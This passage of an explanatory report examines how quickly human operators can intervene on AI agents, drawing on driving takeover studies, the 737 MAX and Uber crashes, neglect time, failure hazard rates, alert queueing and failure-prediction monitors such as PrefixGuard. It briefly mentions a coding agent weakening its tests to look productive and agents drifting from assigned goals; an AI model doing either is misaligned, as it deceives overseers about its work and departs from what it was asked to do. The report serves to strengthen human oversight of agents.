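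Drivers take even longer to steer steadily again. In *Transition to Manual*, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) had drivers in a simulator take over from a highly automated car and measured how much the car wandered within its lane. The drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. They steered more steadily when the handover came at a predictable time than when the car handed over because they had looked away.

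*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets a minimum time that cars that keep themselves in lane on motorway-type roads, at up to 130 km/h, must give the driver to take over. When the system reaches its limits, it alerts the driver and keeps driving. The alert must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and must become more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't take over, the car stops itself, but it must wait until at least 10 seconds after the alert started before it begins to do so. After a severe failure, it may begin at once.

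The regulation's ten seconds is nearly four times the average takeover time and slightly more than the 8.7 seconds that researchers' recommendations imply, but only about a quarter of the time Merat's drivers needed to steer steadily. The regulation can allow a fairly short time because the car brakes to a stop if the driver fails to respond. From 100 km/h, braking at the regulation's normal limit of 4 metres per second squared takes about another 7 seconds. If the handover is predictable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must alert the driver early enough that it can still stop before that point.

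The regulation also deals with some of the extreme cases that are lost in averages. The car must check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and head movement, and warn her if it has detected fewer than two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds. If she takes hold of the wheel after an alert, the car hands over control only if she also appears attentive, which it judges mainly from where she is looking. A driver can pass these checks without understanding what is wrong, so even this regulation tests little beyond the first two parts of a response.

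### The four seconds assumed for the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds to a control failure involving MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed one second for recognising an emergency and three for reacting, according to BNN Bloomberg. According to reasoning quoted in Bellamy (2019), MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over 1 degree, which a pilot should easily overcome.

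Little evidence supported the four-second figure. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and other civil aviation authorities looked for studies supporting the guidance on recognition and reaction times and found none. The panel wrote, in a passage quoted by AIN (2019), that accidents showed pilots might take significantly longer.

A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee (2020). At the same rate of movement, the stabiliser would turn 2.7 degrees in 10 seconds. Boeing still assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, which helped classify the failure as "major", a less severe category, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

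Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a faulty sensor set off MCAS: Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, with 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, with 157. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised how Boeing had tested its assumption that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not reproduce the sensor fault that could cause the movement, so its pilots had only one problem to identify. The accident crews also faced a control column that shook to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

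The correct response was to use two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. Three crews faced nearly the same fault, and each responded differently.

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was making them automatically. The captain switched off the trim motor, switched it on again, saw the problem return and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew then flew to their destination using manual trim.

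The next day's crew didn't work out the cause. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered it each time with the electric trim switches, though not fully the last few times. A study that measured response time to the first control input would have recorded a response every time.

The Ethiopian captain began to counter the first movement about 12 seconds after it started. The crew then discussed the cut-out switches and used them. This was the correct action, but it came too late to be enough by itself, because the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder showed electric trim working again about half a minute before the crash, which suggests that the motor was back on.

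The NTSB recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider the effect of all the alerts a failure might cause, and that new cockpit systems show pilots which action comes first. Multiple alerts can slow responses in software too. An engineer who gets a notice about a production session, two failed backups and a dozen customer complaints will take longer to respond than one who gets only the first notice.

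### Remote pilots and traffic alerts

Pilots who fly an aircraft from the ground need extra steps to avoid other traffic. They judge the conflict from a display, may have to ask air traffic control for permission to turn, then enter the new course and send it to the aircraft. In simulator trials of "detect-and-avoid" systems for these aircraft, NASA timed the stages separately, from the alert to the pilot's first input and on to the command that changed the aircraft's course. The total time is closer to what an operator needs to intervene than the time a driver takes to first touch the brake, because it includes choosing a manoeuvre and sending it.

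NASA's work informed DO-365, the standard that the US aviation standards body RTCA published in 2017. It uses a sequence of alerts. A corrective alert comes on average at least 55 seconds before the aircraft get too close, which gives the pilot time to consult air traffic control. A warning alert, which means the pilot must manoeuvre at once, comes on average at least 25 seconds before that point. This is six times the four seconds assumed for the MAX, although the tasks differ. Because these times are averages, some alerts can come later, for example when the other aircraft turns suddenly.

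### Why supervising slows people down

People who have been supervising a machine respond more slowly and with less understanding than people who have been doing the work themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. An operator who controls a plant by hand knows its current state because each adjustment shows her how it is behaving. When a machine takes over the adjustments, she loses track of the plant's state and gets out of practice. The designer still expects her to take over when the machine fails, which is likely to be when the plant is hardest to control.

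Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator alerted by an alarm needs the same knowledge but has to gather it while the plant is going wrong.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes choices. The level of help ranged from none to full automation. When the program failed and participants had to decide alone, those who had relied on full automation took longer and understood the situation less well than the others, though they had taken in the basic information about as well. Participants who had kept a part in the decisions were less affected. Endsley and Kiris concluded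 that the most likely cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively watching the program solve it.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As machines took over more of the work, routine performance improved and people's workload tended to fall, but people coped worse when the machine failed. This was most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. AI agents are well past that point, since most of what they do is choose the next action. The experiments covered different tasks, so the combined result shows the direction of the effect but doesn't give a delay in seconds.

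Driving research supports the same conclusion. In a statistical model by Zhang and colleagues, a typical driver in an urgent situation takes an estimated 2.15 seconds to make a first input when the car does the monitoring, and 1.62 seconds in a less automated car that the driver has to monitor. The half-second difference is small compared with the minutes an engineer might need, but it again excludes the time needed to understand the situation.

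Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic plant simulator and found that more automation did not bring the expected drawbacks. Professionals who know a plant thoroughly may regain an understanding of its current state faster than laboratory participants who have just learned a task. If so, the laboratory results probably apply better to ordinary users of AI agents than to specialists who know the code and the database.

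Attention also fades over a watch. Norman Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer move in small steps round a blank clock face and to report the occasional double step. They missed clearly more double steps in the second half-hour than in the first, but their performance declined little after that. He was interested in wartime radar operators, who also spent hours waiting for a faint and rare signal.

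A loud alert largely removes the need for that kind of watching, but the operator still lacks the understanding she would have gained by doing the work. Without an alert, she lacks that understanding and also has to keep watch.

Practice and predictability help drivers respond faster. They were about a second faster at their second takeover and half a second faster when they could anticipate the alert. Mackworth found that alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept performance up. Endsley and Kiris's results suggest leaving some decisions to the operator, although the operator then has to do some of the work that automation had taken over.

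### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on the operator behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The US safety board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the car detected and when the operator received an alert.

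| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's sensors first detect Herzberg |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The software keeps changing its classification of her and fails to predict her path |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and suppresses its response for one second |
| about 1 s | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
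| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had built in the one-second delay to prevent unnecessary hard braking. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The intervention window was therefore 5.6 seconds and the lead time only 0.2 seconds. The shortest of the 520 average response times that Zhang and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds, so nobody could have acted on that alert in time.

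By a rough calculation, a typical driver alerted when the car first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, would have stopped with almost 30 metres to spare. The car was then about 112 metres away and travelling at about 20 metres per second. Zhang and colleagues' model estimates that a driver holding a device in an urgent situation takes 2.71 seconds to make a first input, or 54 metres at that speed. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would take another 29 metres. At first detection, however, the software had classified Herzberg as a vehicle and did not predict a collision. A system that sounded an alert for every such object would have produced constant false alarms.

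The operator could have seen Herzberg without an alert. She had been looking down at her phone, and the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had earlier put two people in each test car but had cut this to one by the time of the crash. She had to stay alert through long, uneventful drives in a car that rarely needed her to intervene. Mackworth's participants did badly at this kind of task after half an hour.

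### Which of these times apply to AI agents

The times differ by a factor of more than a thousand, mostly because they cover different parts of the response.

| Task | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover from a car in real traffic, 1,143 cases | 1.14 s on average | Resuming control |
| Takeover from a car, mostly in simulators | 2.72 s on average | First braking, steering or button press |
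| Avoiding an obstacle after a takeover | about 8.7 s | Average takeover plus the extra time implied by researchers' recommendations |
| Boeing test pilot, unwanted MCAS activation | more than 10 s | Diagnosis and response |
| Ethiopian Airlines captain | about 12 s | Start of the first nose-down movement to his first trim input |
| Returning to manual driving | 35–40 s | Until steering is steady |
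| Starting a shift at a manually run plant | 15–30 min | Getting a feel for the process (an observation, not a timed experiment) |

An engineer who has to find out why an agent opened a production session is in much the same position as the plant operator, and shares some of the MAX crews' difficulty with unclear evidence. A driver can usually see the obstacle, but the engineer has to work out the cause from a record of commands, files and messages that she didn't write. The mistake may have happened hundreds of steps before the alert. The driving times are useful for simpler jobs, such as pressing a stop button while already watching the agent.

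Reading alone can take longer than most of the times in the table. The five agents mentioned earlier exchanged 7,230 words over one trivia question, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. An engineer would search the record instead of reading all of it, and a good summary could save her more time, but she would then depend on the search or summary to find the relevant step.

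Apparently no one has published a measurement of how long people take to diagnose a fault from an AI agent's long record after an alert. Researchers could measure this by replaying recorded runs to engineers who don't know when an alert will come, then timing them from the alert until they identify the fault and choose a safe action. They would also have to count the engineers who choose the wrong action or never respond. The driving averages leave out people who didn't respond, and the Lion Air crew responded more than 20 times without finding the cause.

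## How long an agent can be left unattended, and how many one person can watch

The response times above come from people supervising a single system, most of them seated at its controls. Someone who uses AI agents to save labour wants to start one and go to a meeting, or run twenty at once. The time she can leave an agent unattended depends on how its work deteriorates without her, and the number she can run depends on how much of her time each one takes.

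### Neglect time

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. In the study, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes while arithmetic problems and a second robot took up some of their attention. Performance was measured as speed of progress towards the goal, as a percentage of the fastest possible. After 30 seconds alone, a robot with a list of waypoints to follow was still performing at about 40%. Robots that had instructions only for the next junction, or that the students steered by joystick, were at or near zero by then.

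Neglect time depends on the lowest performance the operator will accept. An operator who accepted 30% of capacity could leave the waypoint robot alone for more than 30 seconds, but one who wanted 50% had to return sooner. Similarly, a coding agent might have a neglect time of an hour on a throwaway prototype and a few minutes on a production database.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also warn that a robot heading into a dead end can seem effective because it is quickly getting closer to its target. Similarly, a coding agent that weakens its tests to make them pass would look productive. Researchers can instead measure how long users leave a robot alone, but this partly reflects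 trust, since users who distrust a robot intervene sooner.

### How often to check

Maintenance engineers have a similar problem with machines that deteriorate between inspections. A pump bearing, for example, may vibrate for weeks before it seizes. They call the point at which deterioration becomes detectable the potential failure (P) and the point at which the machine no longer does its job the functional failure (F). The time between them is the P-F interval. For an AI agent, the P-F interval is the intervention window if F is the harm deadline.

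The P-F interval limits how far apart the checks can be. In the worst case, the trouble becomes detectable just after a check, so nobody finds it until the next one, and the operator then still needs time to intervene. She can be sure of finishing in time only if

checking interval + time needed ≤ P-F interval

Suppose the P-F interval is 40 minutes and the operator needs 15 minutes to intervene. If she checks every 20 minutes, she finishes at most 35 minutes after the first sign of trouble. If she checks every 30 minutes, she may finish after 45 minutes, which is 5 minutes too late. The longest safe checking interval is 25 minutes.

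The 30-minute schedule would still work most of the time. If trouble starts at a random moment between checks, the operator is late only when the next check is more than 25 minutes away, which happens in 5 out of 30 cases (17%). Checking every 40 minutes, to match the 40-minute interval, would make her late in 38% of cases.

The rule assumes that a check always finds the trouble. If a check finds it only 80% of the time, the operator may want two chances to catch it. Twice the checking interval plus the time needed must then fit into the 40 minutes, so she has to check every 12.5 minutes. Two independent checks would find 96% of the trouble, but a person who overlooks a subtle error once may well overlook it again for the same reason.

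The time an operator needs also includes catching up. Crandall and colleagues note that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator works out what state it is in, so she has to turn back to it before its performance reaches the threshold. In the invented database episode, the window was eight minutes and the engineer needed four, so she would have had to check at least every four minutes. That would have left her little time for other work, so she relied on a monitoring program.

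An engineer can estimate the P-F interval of a bearing from the records of many similar bearings. But AI agents' tasks vary so much that an estimate from one may not apply to another. Some of their failures also have no obvious point P. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), goal drift, an agent's departure from its assigned objective, is hard to detect in real time because it emerges gradually from actions that each look plausible. A better check can lengthen the interval by detecting the drift earlier. The next section covers detectors designed to predict failure.

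### Whether elapsed time is a warning

The hazard is the rate at which runs fail at a given moment, among those that haven't failed yet. It determines whether an operator should worry more about an agent that has been running for five hours than about one that started five minutes ago.

With a constant hazard, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If the half-life is 60 minutes, the share of runs still going well after t minutes is

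share still going well = 2^(−t/60)

Half of the runs last at least an hour, and a quarter last at least two. An agent that has worked well for five hours has the same 50% chance of getting through the next hour as one that has just started, so operators can't tell from the length of a run whether it is about to fail.

The chance that the agent has failed since the last check rises from 21% after 20 minutes to 50% after an hour. The operator should therefore keep checking at even intervals, with no reason to check more often late in the run.

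If the hazard is constant, an absence equal to the average time to failure is also too long. With a half-life of 60 minutes, the average is 87 minutes because a few runs last very long, and 63% of runs have failed by then. Neglect time is also an average, so an operator who wants to return before trouble starts usually needs to come back well before the neglect time ends.

Statisticians often describe a changing hazard with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k to the formula:

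share still going well = 2^(−(t/60)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1. It rises over time when k is above 1, as it does for a worn bearing, and falls when k is below 1, as it would if most failures came from misunderstanding the task at the start. All the runs in the following table have a 50% chance of lasting an hour.

| Hazard | Chance of failing in the first 30 minutes | In the next 30 minutes, after 1 good hour | In the next 30 minutes, after 2 good hours |
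|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 37% | 17% | 14% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 16% | 58% | 79% |

If the hazard rises, the operator should check more often as the run goes on, or divide the work into shorter runs. If it falls, she should do most of her checking at the start.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured how often agents completed 170 tasks, mostly in software, and how long people took to do the same tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard explained the results fairly well, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task. On this account, a long task is a series of smaller ones, and the agent must complete them all to succeed. Doubling the length of a task squares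 the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on a one-hour task succeeds a quarter of the time on a two-hour task.

The best agent in those data, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes. A constant hazard implies that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 19 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take less than a minute. METR's estimate for 80% success was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

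An operator can't use these half-lives directly as neglect times. The half-lives are measured in minutes of human work, so an agent that works ten times as fast as a person would reach a 59-minute half-life in about six minutes. They also count every failed task, including those where the agent gave up without doing any harm.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a k below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. The result persuaded Ord that agents probably don't have a constant hazard (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, 2026). If the hazard does fall, an operator could watch an agent less closely once it had got through the early part of its work.

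However, the evidence for a falling hazard is weak. Hamilton's curve fitted better than METR's for seven models and worse for another seven. Hamilton also notes that longer tasks tend to be harder, so the data don't separate the effect of time from the effect of difficulty.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one, as Ord warned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of its tasks and 180 minutes on the rest. Overall, 29% of runs fail in the first 20 minutes, but of those that last an hour, 13% fail in the next 20 minutes. The rate falls because most runs on the hard tasks have failed by then, leaving mainly runs on the easy tasks, while the hazard on each task stays the same.

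*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that curves of success against task length, like those METR and Hamilton fitted, can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precise the measurements are. Zhao therefore compares repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the hazard rises, the chance that both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task less than twice as long. This method works even when some tasks are harder than others, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

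In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. Pairs of runs from different batches suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models in the earlier data release, but for only three of the five leading models with enough data for this comparison in the later release. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

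Zhao's conclusion also depends on assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that a 30-minute task resembles the first 30 minutes of a longer one. If longer tasks are harder per minute from the start, the same pattern would appear even if the agent's performance didn't decline during a run. The study has a single author, who states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics. The study gives some reason to doubt that the hazard falls during a run, but it doesn't establish that it rises. An operator therefore has no good evidence for checking less often just because a run has gone well so far.

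### How agents decline over long runs

Finding out how long an agent can be left unattended requires experiments that run the same kind of task at several lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) did this with nine models and 10,664 recorded runs. In three types of task, the models had to track account balances, follow a changing variable or edit a string of text. In the fourth, an agent had to use a tool to find each link in a hidden chain.

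| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

These success rates fall faster than a constant hazard would predict. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-link chains, so a constant hazard would give 76% (0.87 squared) for sixteen links, but it completed only 13%. This comparison largely avoids the problem of mixed difficulty, because the longer chains consist of more of the same steps. Across all the tasks, however, a constant chance of failure per step fit best of three simple descriptions in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. The chain figures also appear to come from only 15 runs each, and one small model did better with sixteen links than with four.

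In long runs, the share of steps that the models got right fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard. But the models rarely recovered after an error, and this alone would lower the later average. If every step had the same chance of causing the first mistake, and every step after that mistake were wrong, accuracy would fall throughout the run even though the hazard was constant.

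The decline matters to an operator whatever its cause. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and the agent then carried on without recovering. An operator who checks only the finished result finds the error after the agent has done the rest of the work. Mittal recommends checking individual steps wherever they are easy to test.

Giving agents a shorter record of their earlier work made the decline steeper. On the first three types of task, the odds of success fell by about a third with each doubling of length when the models kept their full history, and by about half when they had a shortened one. Trimming an agent's history to save money may therefore also shorten its neglect time.

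The study has important limits. Mittal used synthetic tasks because a program could mark them exactly, most of the models are now old, and there is only one author. The projections for longer tasks are also unsound. Mittal projects 42% success over eight steps from a mean step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The 42% figure may come from averaging over models, some of which were nearly perfect, but it doesn't follow from the stated method.

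*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents told to maximise profit in a simulated stock market would keep to that goal when news and messages from stakeholders pressed them to cut emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini drifted towards the emissions goal, but the newer models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, however, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a related test, the agent had to pursue low emissions and then switch to profit. Models drifted more when they took over after a longer emissions phase.

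The contents of an agent's history may therefore be a better warning for an operator than the length of the run. Replacing a drifting agent with a better model may not help if the new model receives the old agent's history. In the test with the longer emissions phase, most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable shares they already held. An operator would have needed to check the whole portfolio to notice this, because the latest purchases looked correct.

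These runs lasted only about 30 to 50 steps, and each stock market condition had only ten runs. A smaller experiment with a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting. The findings are a reason to check what an agent has inherited, but they don't show how many steps or hours it can safely run unattended.

### Fan-out

An operator can use one agent's neglect time to attend to others. Crandall and colleagues define interaction time as the expected time a person must spend with a robot to bring it back to peak performance. Fan-out is the number of similar robots one person can serve.

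Suppose an agent can run alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. While it runs, the operator can serve 30 / 5 = 6 other agents before she has to return to it. With the original agent, that makes seven:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Either doubling the neglect time to 60 minutes or halving the interaction time to 2.5 minutes raises the fan-out to 13. Better summaries of an agent's work can therefore be as useful as a more reliable agent.

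The formula assumes the agents are alike. When they differ, each one must be able to run alone long enough for the operator to serve all the others. Suppose she has three agents that each need 5 minutes of attention. Two can run alone for an hour, but the third can run alone for only 6 minutes. Serving the first two takes 10 minutes, so the third will fall below its threshold, even though the average neglect time is 42 minutes.

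The formula also assumes that the agents work independently. Crandall and colleagues used measurements from single robots to predict how quickly another 24 people would complete a search with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, some teams finished sooner than predicted because any robot could collect any target, so their operators left robots in different areas and ignored those with no target nearby. AI agents that edit the same program may finish later than predicted, because a change by one can create work for the operator on another.

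Interaction time tends to grow with the number of agents. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what to do and giving the instruction. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and so does remembering what each one was doing. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the effort of understanding each robot's situation is the main limit on fan-out (the number of robots one person can operate at once), however capable the robots are.

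Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the basic formula also leaves out false alarms. If each agent in the first example also raises one false alarm per cycle, and each alarm takes 2 minutes to dismiss, the fan-out falls from seven to about five.

### The waiting that fan-out leaves out

A person can usually work on only one complex problem at a time, so an agent may have to wait for her attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the formula:

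fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An agent may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs help. Suppose the agents in the 30-minute example wait an average of 2 minutes for her to become free and 8 minutes for her to notice the problem. The fan-out then falls from 7 to 30 / (5 + 10) + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays by asking 12 people to supervise four simulated military drones. Participants replanned routes, and in most versions they also gave the commands to arm and fire weapons.

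| Delay | Average |
|---|---|
| Working out and giving an instruction | 81.5 s |
| Waiting while the operator dealt with another drone | 35.0 s |
| Waiting because the operator hadn't noticed the problem | 263.7 s |

Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. Including the delays reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was smallest when the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Even then, participants failed to notice some drones that needed new plans.

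Another version, meant to reduce workload, highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. Participants became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected current problems. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The long delays before people noticed a problem are more informative, because they show how much an operator can miss while watching only four systems.

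A reliable alert would remove much of the delay in noticing, but the operator could still be busy when it arrives.

### When alerts queue

Suppose one operator is responsible for 20 agents. Each agent raises an alert every two hours on average, so she receives 10 an hour. Each alert takes her 4 minutes on average, so she can handle 15 an hour. She is therefore busy two-thirds of the time.

The alerts come at random, however, and some arrive while she is still dealing with an earlier one. In the simplest queueing model, the alerts are independent of each other, the times to handle them follow an exponential distribution, and she takes them in order of arrival. If ρ is the share of her time that the alerts take up, then

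mean wait = 4 × ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes

share not finished within 15 minutes = e^(−15 × (1 − ρ) / 4)

When alerts take up two-thirds of an operator's time (ρ = 2/3), an alert waits an average of 8 minutes before she starts on it, twice the average of 4 minutes she needs to handle it. About 29% of alerts are still unfinished 15 minutes after they arrive.

| Agents | Share of the operator's time | Mean wait | Not finished within 15 minutes |
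|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 2 min | 8% |
| 20 | 67% | 8 min | 29% |
| 25 | 83% | 20 min | 54% |
| 28 | 93% | 56 min | 78% |
| 50 | 167% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

Going from 20 to 25 agents increases the operator's work by a quarter but makes the mean wait two and a half times as long. With a neglect time of two hours and an interaction time of 4 minutes, the basic fan-out formula gives a limit of 31 agents. In the queue, however, the wait grows without limit at 30 agents, because the operator has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, 21 agents would keep the operator busy 70% of the time.

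With 50 agents, 25 alerts arrive each hour and the operator handles 15, so the backlog grows by 10 an hour. This assumes that agents keep working and raising alerts while earlier ones wait. If each agent instead stops at an approval gate until she answers, the queue can never exceed 50 alerts. Each agent then works for two hours on average and waits about 80 minutes, including the 4 minutes she spends on its alert, so it is idle 40% of the time.

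The wait also depends on how much handling times vary, because a few difficult cases delay every alert behind them. If every alert took exactly 4 minutes, the mean wait with 20 agents would be 4 minutes instead of 8. In the earlier lognormal example, the median response took 4 minutes but the mean was 5.5. If the operator were occupied for the whole of each response, 20 agents would take up 92% of her time, rather than the two-thirds estimated from the median, and the mean wait would be almost an hour.

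Real alerts may also arrive together. If the agents share a database and it fails, all 20 may raise an alert within a minute. The last alert would wait 76 minutes on average, even if the operator was free when the first arrived. These alarm floods are a familiar problem in process plants.

Alerts wait less if two operators share a queue. For 20 agents with independent alerts, a second operator would cut the mean wait from 8 minutes to 30 seconds, and the share of alerts not finished within 15 minutes from 29% to 3%. Two operators sharing 40 agents would each be as busy as one operator with 20, but the mean wait would be about 3 minutes, because an alert waits only when both operators are busy.

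## How far ahead a warning comes and how much of that time is usable

If an alert waits eight minutes in a queue, an operator may still have time to prevent a loss that was an hour away, but not one that was five minutes away. Several research groups have built detectors that try to predict an AI agent's failure while the agent is still working, and the best raise an alert well before many failing runs end. It is less clear how much of that time an operator could use, because researchers measure it in steps instead of minutes, and usually up to the end of the run, which may come long after the harm.

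### Horizon, lead time and usable lead time

A detector's horizon is how far ahead its developers train it to predict failure. With a ten-minute horizon, it estimates the chance that the agent will fail within the next ten minutes. Lead time is the time from the alert to the harm deadline on a particular run. A long horizon doesn't guarantee a long lead time, because a detector with a ten-minute horizon may not raise an alert until two minutes before the deadline.

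The operator can't spend all of the lead time thinking. What she has left for understanding and deciding is

usable lead time = lead time − delivery − queueing − execution

Suppose a detector alerts the engineer six minutes before her agent would delete a table. The message takes half a minute to reach her phone, and she spends two minutes finishing with another agent. Revoking the password and waiting for the session to close takes another minute. She has 6 − 0.5 − 2 − 1 = 2.5 minutes to work out what is wrong and choose a response.

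A slow detector also uses up lead time. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector that reached each decision 31 to 106 times faster than a method that asked the large language model GPT-5.2 to judge the run so far.

### Why earlier alerts bring more false alarms

A lower threshold means more false alarms, as with the engineer's monitor. But when a detector updates the run's risk score after each step, a lower threshold can also make the alert come earlier, and never makes it come later. In this invented example, the risk score climbs during a failing run of 20 steps, and the developer also has the scores of 100 healthy runs.

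| Threshold | Alert on the failing run | Steps left | Healthy runs that raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Step 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.6 | Step 11 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | Step 6 | 14 | 30 |

The lowest threshold gives the operator ten more steps of warning than the highest, but it also interrupts her with false alarms in 30 of the 100 healthy runs. Baidya and colleagues gave their detector a single setting for this trade-off, so that a company could choose earlier alerts where safety is at stake and fewer false alarms on a busy support desk.

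### How PrefixGuard predicts failure

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on recordings of finished runs, labeled only with each run's final outcome and not with the step at which it went wrong. Training turns that outcome into a label for every step. With a horizon of three, a step counts as a danger sign if the run fails within three more steps. Earlier steps count as safe, even if the agent has already made the fatal mistake. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run counts as a danger sign.

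At each step of a run, the detector records the agent's action, the tool it used and the result. It converts this text into word frequencies and uses them to sort the step into event types learned in training. A small neural network with a running memory then updates the risk score. Because of this memory, an event's effect on the score depends on the events before it. The scoring does not use a large language model.

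The program sets the threshold using successful runs that were left out of training. It records the highest risk score in each run and picks a threshold that about 10% of such runs would exceed. With 99 successful runs, the threshold goes just above the 90th-lowest score, so the nine runs with higher scores would have raised false alarms. The 10% rate holds for new successful runs only on average, and only if they resemble the runs used to set the threshold.

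Huang and colleagues tested the detector on four benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks: WebArena (using websites), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (varied tasks that test written instructions for agents) and TerminalBench (command-line work). Averaged over the horizons, the share of failed runs it caught ranged from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. Its average lead was 0.15 to 0.39, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for four older methods.

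The paper's appendix defines lead as the share of the run remaining at the first alert, not as a number of seconds or steps. This share is averaged over all failed runs, with a missed failure counting as zero. A lead of .20 could therefore mean that every failing run raises an alert with 20% of the run left, or that half raise one with 40% left and the rest raise none.

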